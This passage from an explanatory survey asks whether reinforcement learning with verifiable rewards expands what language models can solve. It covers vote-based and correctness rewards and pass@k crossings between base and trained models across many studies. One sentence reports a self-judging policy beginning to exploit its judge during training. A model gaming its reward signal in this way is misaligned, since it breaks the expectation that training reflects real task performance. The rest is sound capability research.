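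Some methods use no labels or proofs but still bring in information beyond one model's votes. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) pools the judgements of several models and comes close to the results of training on true answers. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) has a model build labels for large problems from solutions to smaller ones. In a grid-navigation task, 99.1% of these labels were right in the first round and 93.8% in the twelfth, while every label the model gave directly was wrong. A model can therefore work out more than its votes show if the task divides neatly into parts.

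He and colleagues found something similar with Countdown, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. They had the model judge its own solutions, and its accuracy kept rising. The accuracy of the rewards fell around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the judge, but then recovered.

### What true answers add

On average, votes alone gave Wang and colleagues' models 58–70% of the gain from true answers. The share was much higher on MATH-500 than on the three hardest tests, the 2024 and 2025 AIME and a 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, for the two larger models:

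| Model | Share of the gain on MATH-500 | Share of the gain on the three hardest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 85% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 86% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 79% | 39% |

The smallest model is an exception, but even with true answers it averaged under 5% on the hard tests, so it had little to gain from an answer key there.

Rewarding the majority answer should work less well on hard problems, because the majority is wrong more often. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2025 problems. In the example where a wrong answer starts at 40% and the right one at 30%, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the right answer towards zero, while a correctness reward drives it towards 100%. A correctness reward can therefore make the right answer the most likely one even when a wrong answer starts out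 ahead, as long as the right answer turns up at all.

The two rewards also differ when no response is right. A correctness reward then gives every response 0, and the policy doesn't change. A vote still rewards the most common answer, so training makes that wrong answer more likely unless the responses are unanimous. This happens often on a large set of hard problems, which is probably one reason training on true answers can continue long after training on votes has collapsed.

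## Can the trained model solve problems the base model cannot?

If RLVR only reweights answers the base model already gives, the base model should solve every problem the trained model solves, given enough attempts. Researchers test this by comparing the two models' pass@k at large $k$.

### How the two curves can cross

Suppose a test has ten problems, and the base model solves each on 2% of its attempts. After training, the model solves eight of them on 90% of its attempts and never solves the other two. The base model's pass@k is $1-0.98^k$, and the trained model's is $0.8\,(1-0.1^k)$.

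| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 72% |
| 8 | 15% | 80% |
| 64 | 73% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The curves cross at about 80 attempts. Training has made the model far more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve two of the problems the base model could, and it solves no new ones.

A test that stops at 256 attempts can't distinguish a problem the trained model can no longer solve from one it solves only rarely. If the model solved each of the two lost problems once in 1,000 attempts on average, rather than never, its pass@256 would be about 85%, and with 4,096 attempts it would solve nearly all ten.

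### The April 2025 comparison

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions of each that other researchers had trained using GRPO and correctness rewards alone. They drew up to 128 responses per problem on most of the six tests and up to 1,024 on the hardest. The trained models led at small $k$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$.

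Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, two models with especially strong AIME results, began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on the 2024 exam but also eventually fell behind them. Two programming models, one with 14 billion parameters, and a Qwen model that answers questions about diagrams showed a similar pattern.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from a set of olympiad mathematics, and tested it on 821 others:

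| GRPO steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly moved. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. In a comparison of six algorithms on the same problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the algorithms finished slightly above the base model. So not every kind of RLVR immediately narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

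The trained model's less varied output explains some of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its output was as varied, token by token, as the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly but did not close the gap. Drawing 32 responses per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little. A small KL penalty, which should keep the trained model close to the base model, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

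### Whether the base model already had the solutions

An average doesn't show which problems each model solves, so Yue and colleagues also listed them. On the 2024 AIME, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model missed, but failed on four that the starting model solved.

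They then read the base model's correct answers to its hardest problems to check whether it had just guessed. For 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, at least one response had valid reasoning. On the AIME, they first removed problems whose answers were easy to guess, then found valid reasoning for five of the six hard problems they could judge. The samples are small, but they rule out guessing as the explanation for most of the base model's successes.

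A third analysis used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\text{PPL}(y)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid q,\,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Yue and colleagues collected 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained model for each of two AIME problems. They then computed the base model's perplexity on every response, which is lower when the base model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens. The trained model's responses had perplexities similar to those of the base model's own lower-perplexity responses. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's output.

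Perplexity is weak evidence for that conclusion, even apart from the two-problem sample, because it averages over every token. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one step that the base model would take once in 10,000 attempts. Compared with a step the model was certain to take, this step raises the average surprise per token by $\log(10{,}000)/1000\approx0.009$, which raises the perplexity by less than 1%. A solution can therefore have ordinary perplexity even if the base model almost never finds it.

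Finally, Yue and colleagues compared RLVR with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions clearly beat the base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns while RLVR can't. But R1 had developed much of its reasoning through RLVR, so the comparison doesn't show what RLVR did for the large model. It shows that a small model learns more from a large model's solutions than from its own successes.

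### Zero probability and negligible probability

The ideal formula for reweighting can't raise a probability of exactly zero, but language models rarely assign one. Wu and colleagues, in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore replace the support with an "empirical support", the right answers whose probability is above a small threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\operatorname{supp}_\varepsilon(\pi)=\{\,y \text{ correct} : \pi(y\mid q)>\varepsilon\,\}$$

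The threshold depends on how many responses one draws. After 8,192 failures in a row, one can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 1 in 2,700. Training can therefore still find rare successes on problems that the model appears unable to solve. If a training set contained 10,000 problems that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts, and the model wrote 16 responses to each, one pass through the set would produce about 16 successes for the reward to strengthen.

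Wu and colleagues sampled between 1,024 and 16,384 responses per problem from several pairs of base and trained models, and counted the problems each model solved at least once. A problem is "lost" if only the base model solved it and "gained" if only the trained model did.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Lost | Gained | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B (second version) | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
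| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 104 | 83 | 599 |

For every model, the problems it could no longer solve after training outnumbered the ones it could newly solve. The paper concludes that RLVR mostly preserves the base model's abilities, occasionally adds to them and more often removes some.

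The raw counts make gains look rarer than they are, however, because the base models had already solved most of the problems. In mathematics, the ProRL model gained 9 of the 136 problems its base model had missed (6.6%) and lost 62 of the 1,411 it had solved (4.4%), so the rate of gain was higher than the rate of loss. Outside mathematics, the rate of loss was higher, at 9.8% compared with 5.5% for gains. Some gains and losses are also due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts may well fail to solve it in the next 8,192.

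### Longer training on more varied tasks

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, is the best-known reply to the April 2025 results. It argues that earlier experiments stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. According to Wu and colleagues, its recipe starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. To counter loss of variety, it adds several measures to GRPO, including looser upper clipping, a KL penalty and regular replacement of the reference model.

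*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged training of the same starting model with a similar recipe, and reports improvements of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The gain was far larger on puzzles than in the subjects RLVR researchers usually test, which fits the claim that familiar mathematics is a poor place to look for new abilities. But a higher average score alone doesn't show that the base model would have failed with more attempts.

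Wu and colleagues' counts test this directly because they include puzzles that *ProRL* had singled out as hard for the base model. On a few of these, such as a graph-colouring task with 20 vertices and a one-dimensional pattern puzzle, the trained model solved problems that the base model could not. On others, such as counting animals' legs and working out family relationships, it failed on some problems that the base model could solve. With 8,192 attempts at the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 28 of the 30 problems and the first version of ProRL solved 25. Prolonged training therefore produced some gains on particular tasks, but not the general expansion that *ProRL*'s title suggests.

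### Gains hidden by losses

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, because the score reflects only the net of problems gained and lost. Chen, Zheng and colleagues measured gains and losses separately in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the roughly 7,500 MATH training problems. Before and during training, they drew 256 responses to each of 976 problems from three other tests.

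The base model solved 711 of these problems and missed 265. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of the 265. By the end, it solved only 38 of them and failed 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved, so its total was 114 lower than the base model's.

How many of the changes are real? If a problem's success rate has not changed, each correct response is equally likely to fall in either batch of 256. The chance that all $c$ correct responses fall in one particular batch is then

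$$\binom{256}{c}\Big/\binom{512}{c}$$

which is 50% for one correct response, 25% for two and 3% for five. Of the 38 final gains, only 17 rested on two or more correct responses and 3 on five or more. Of the 152 losses, 91 were problems that the base model had solved at least twice and 32 were problems that it had solved at least five times. The losses are much better established than the gains. The evidence for gains is a little stronger over the whole run, since 68 of the 265 problems were solvable at two checkpoints in a row.

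Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to GRPO training mostly on problems the model can already solve. If a problem has success rate $p$, a small rise in $p$ raises its pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. At $k=256$ that factor is 256 when $p$ is zero, about 20 when $p$ is 1%, and 0.0005 when $p$ is 5%. GRPO learns almost entirely from problems where at least one of eight sampled answers is correct, and pass@256 on those problems is usually close to 100% already. Further updates can make the model solve them more reliably, but they can't raise pass@256 much, and they continue to narrow the policy. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average pass@1 on two of the harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

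To find out which problems cause gains, separate training runs each updated the model only on problems with a particular number of successes out of eight. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both harder tests. Training on problems with more successes lowered it, and the drop tended to grow with the number of successes.

GRPO would learn nothing from groups with no successes, so these runs used a rule that penalizes every wrong response, even when all eight are wrong. This can be consistent with the finding by Xiong and colleagues that dropping such groups improved REINFORCE more than any other change, because they measured average accuracy. A penalty can spread probability over more answers, which helps at 256 attempts, without improving the first attempt. The groups with no successes also include many problems that the model can solve, since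 eight responses all fail 66% of the time at a success rate of 5%.

Their final method gives most of its weight to problems with few or no successes and reduces the reward for correct answers. The table compares its pass@256 with that of plain REINFORCE.

| Test | Base model | REINFORCE | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
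| Minerva Math | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Pass@1 still rose by 2.5 to 12.7 points. On three of the four tests, however, the method only preserved what the base model could already do, and the 10-point gain on the AIME comes from three problems in a single training run. The loss of variety therefore looks avoidable, but there is still little evidence that the method substantially expands the range of problems the model can solve.

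### Training on hard problems

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Primacy bias is a network's tendency to rely on what it learned first, even when a new task calls for something else. The researchers sorted MATH training problems by how often Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved them, then trained separate copies of the model for 512 steps on the hard problems, the easy ones and the full set. The table gives pass@128.

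| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems gave the best results on every test, although the model's success rate on those problems hardly rose during training. Its scores were about a point above or below the base model's, so here too the clearer benefit is avoiding lower scores.

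When they extended the hard-problem run to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but it rose steadily on the problems the base model had never solved, and by much more than in training on the full set. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve old ones. They suggest that this reconciles *ProRL* with Yue and colleagues' results. On an unfamiliar puzzle, the base model solves little, so it has little to forget and the gains show in the overall score. In mathematics, it already solves most of the test, and the losses outweigh the gains.

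To see why hard problems are slow to learn, one study compared several trained models with a linear approximation, which predicts a model's outputs from its starting point and the slope there. The approximation was very close for RLVR (a KL divergence of 0.04 to 0.13) but far off for fine-tuning on worked solutions (12.7 to 17.9). RLVR therefore mostly reused the base model's internal features, and a problem that needs different features would take much longer to learn.

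A curriculum can use outside solutions to teach a model what it lacks. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) draw 256 responses to each training problem to find the edge of the model's ability. They fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that edge, then run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They run the whole cycle three times. Across five models, this method raised average pass@256 on MATH-500 and two AIME exams by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. After training, 350 cases were unsolved in total, so the trained models must have failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved.

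This is by far the largest gain in pass@256 in this debate, and the losses are small in comparison. The result doesn't show what a correctness reward can do alone, because the teacher's solutions add new information, even though there are only about 60 of them. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used as a judge, scored only 15.2% on MATH-500 before training and solved only 10% of the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts. A model that reasons well would normally do far better, so many of its responses were probably cut off or lacked a readable answer. If so, a problem could count as newly solved when the model had only learned to finish its answer.

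### Luck and token limits in pass@k

Lucky guesses matter more as $k$ grows, and they may favour the base model because it tries more answers. In one experiment in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026), a small Qwen mathematics model gave an average of 18.2 different answers to a problem before GRPO and 4.0 to 4.4 afterwards. Wen and colleagues found no crossing on the AIME when they used CoT-Pass@K, which also requires sound reasoning, although that measure depends on an unreliable judge. Guessing can't explain every crossing, since Yue and colleagues also found crossings in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

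A limit on response length can distort the comparison more than guessing does. The software usually marks a response wrong if it hits the limit before giving an answer, and base models often write longer, less focused responses than trained ones. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B, which was trained from the same distilled Qwen model as ProRL, with three limits on the same 1,000 problems. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of the base model's responses were cut off, and the curves did not cross. With 16,000, they crossed, but by too little to rule out chance. With 32,000, only 5.6% of the base model's responses were cut off, and the curves clearly crossed.

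### When a crossing is more than noise

Yang's main contribution, published in September 2026, is a test of whether a crossing is real. It works with the difference between the two models on the same problems:

$$D(k)=\text{pass@}k_{\text{trained}}-\text{pass@}k_{\text{base}}$$

Yang computes a band that should contain the whole curve 95% of the time. The test confirms a crossing only if the entire band is above zero at some $k$ and below zero at a larger one. Separate error bars at each $k$ are not enough, because a crossing involves two points on the curve, and the estimates at neighbouring values of $k$ come from the same responses.

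Yang applied the test to nine public models with the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Only one crossing passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence. The curves crossed for all four, at $k$ between 25 and 74, but three of the crossings could have been due to chance.

A crossing that the test fails to confirm may still be real. Yang estimates that, with 1,000 problems and 256 responses each, the test had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss as small as ProRL's appeared to be. Adding problems helps much more than adding responses per problem. With about a million responses and a strict threshold, a test using 4,000 problems with 128 responses each would detect DeepScaleR's loss 88% of the time, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems with 512 responses each.

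For a cleaner test, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set, and allowed 32,000 tokens per response:

| Trained model | Lead at $k=1$ | Lead at $k=128$ | Confirmed crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
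| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

Yue and colleagues were right that the base model can overtake the trained model as the number of attempts grows, and this happened in ProRL despite prolonged training. But the trained models' losses are small, and there was no confirmed loss for the two larger models within 128 attempts.

Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in several ways and drew up to 4,096 responses per problem for 3,000 new problems. Four GRPO versions began to solve fewer problems than the base model at around 200 attempts per problem. They still solved 10 to 17 fewer at 4,096, although the uncertainty bands for all four differences included zero by then. A version fine-tuned on 1,405 reference solutions solved more problems than the base model throughout, and 24 more at 4,096 attempts. This result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding for distillation and doesn't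 depend on a teacher trained with RLVR.

### Which problems a model loses

Yang found that training made some rare successes rarer and others more common. The base model solved 27 of the 1,060 competition problems exactly once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR never solved 59% of these and ProRL never solved 44%, but on the rest, each model's median success rate was seven times the base model's. Across the full set, DeepScaleR never solved 33 problems (3.1%) that the base model solved at least once in 128 attempts, and the number was the same for ProRL. Without those problems, neither trained model's curve crosses the base model's. ProRL's deficit at 128 attempts implies that it also solved about 11 problems that the base model did not.

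ProRL's training made the model better at one AIME problem and worse at another. The base model solved each problem in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model succeeded in 105 attempts at the first and none at the second.

The difference may lie in how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model gives the right answer to two problems 10% of the time. On the first, its other responses are spread evenly over 90 wrong answers, at 1% each. On the second, they all give the same wrong answer. Sharpening with an exponent of 2 raises the right answer on the first problem to

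$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2+90\times0.01^2}\approx 53\%$$

and lowers it on the second to

$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2+0.9^2}\approx 1\%$$

A correctness reward would oppose the second change on a training problem, but not on a new one.

Yang's inspection of the lost problems supports this account. More than 99% of the trained models' responses to them finished normally with a readable answer, so the token limit did not cause the failures. The most common wrong answer to a lost problem made up 51% to 58% of the responses, compared with 32% on equally hard problems that the models had not lost. In half the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer.

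Some of the losses are still due to luck, and others are problems the model can still solve, but very rarely. In an earlier test of ProRL with 22 lost problems, the model solved 9 at least once when Yang increased the number of attempts to 4,352, but never solved the other 13. Yang then gave the model the opening of a correct solution to nine of the problems it found hardest. The first 128 tokens never helped, and even 4,096 tokens led to a right answer only 17% of the time. For these problems, training had done more than make the model choose a bad first step.

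### From small models to the leading systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the controlled runs were short. Yue and colleagues' longest run produced about 460,000 responses, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero's training. In both Wu and colleagues' counts and Yang's test, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models lost fewer problems than the 1.5-billion-parameter ones, but their starting models and training data also differed, so size may not be the reason.

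Developers of the leading 2026 systems do not publish comparable detail about their training, and outside researchers can't draw thousands of responses from a copy of the model saved just before RLVR. Reports on commercial models also tend to describe several kinds of training together. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, credits a coding model's performance to continued pretraining combined with reinforcement learning.

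Leading systems have proved mathematical results that no one had proved before, but these proofs don't isolate the effect of RLVR either. The systems also benefit from pretraining, other fine-tuning, tools and a very large number of attempts. A fair test would give the model from just before RLVR the same tools and the same number of attempts at the same theorem.

The results from small models don't predict how that test would turn out, because the crossings occur on problems that the base model can solve within a few hundred attempts. Suppose a base model proves a theorem once in a million attempts, and training raises the rate to once in a thousand. With 10,000 attempts, the base model would have a 1% chance of finding the proof, and the trained model would almost certainly find it.
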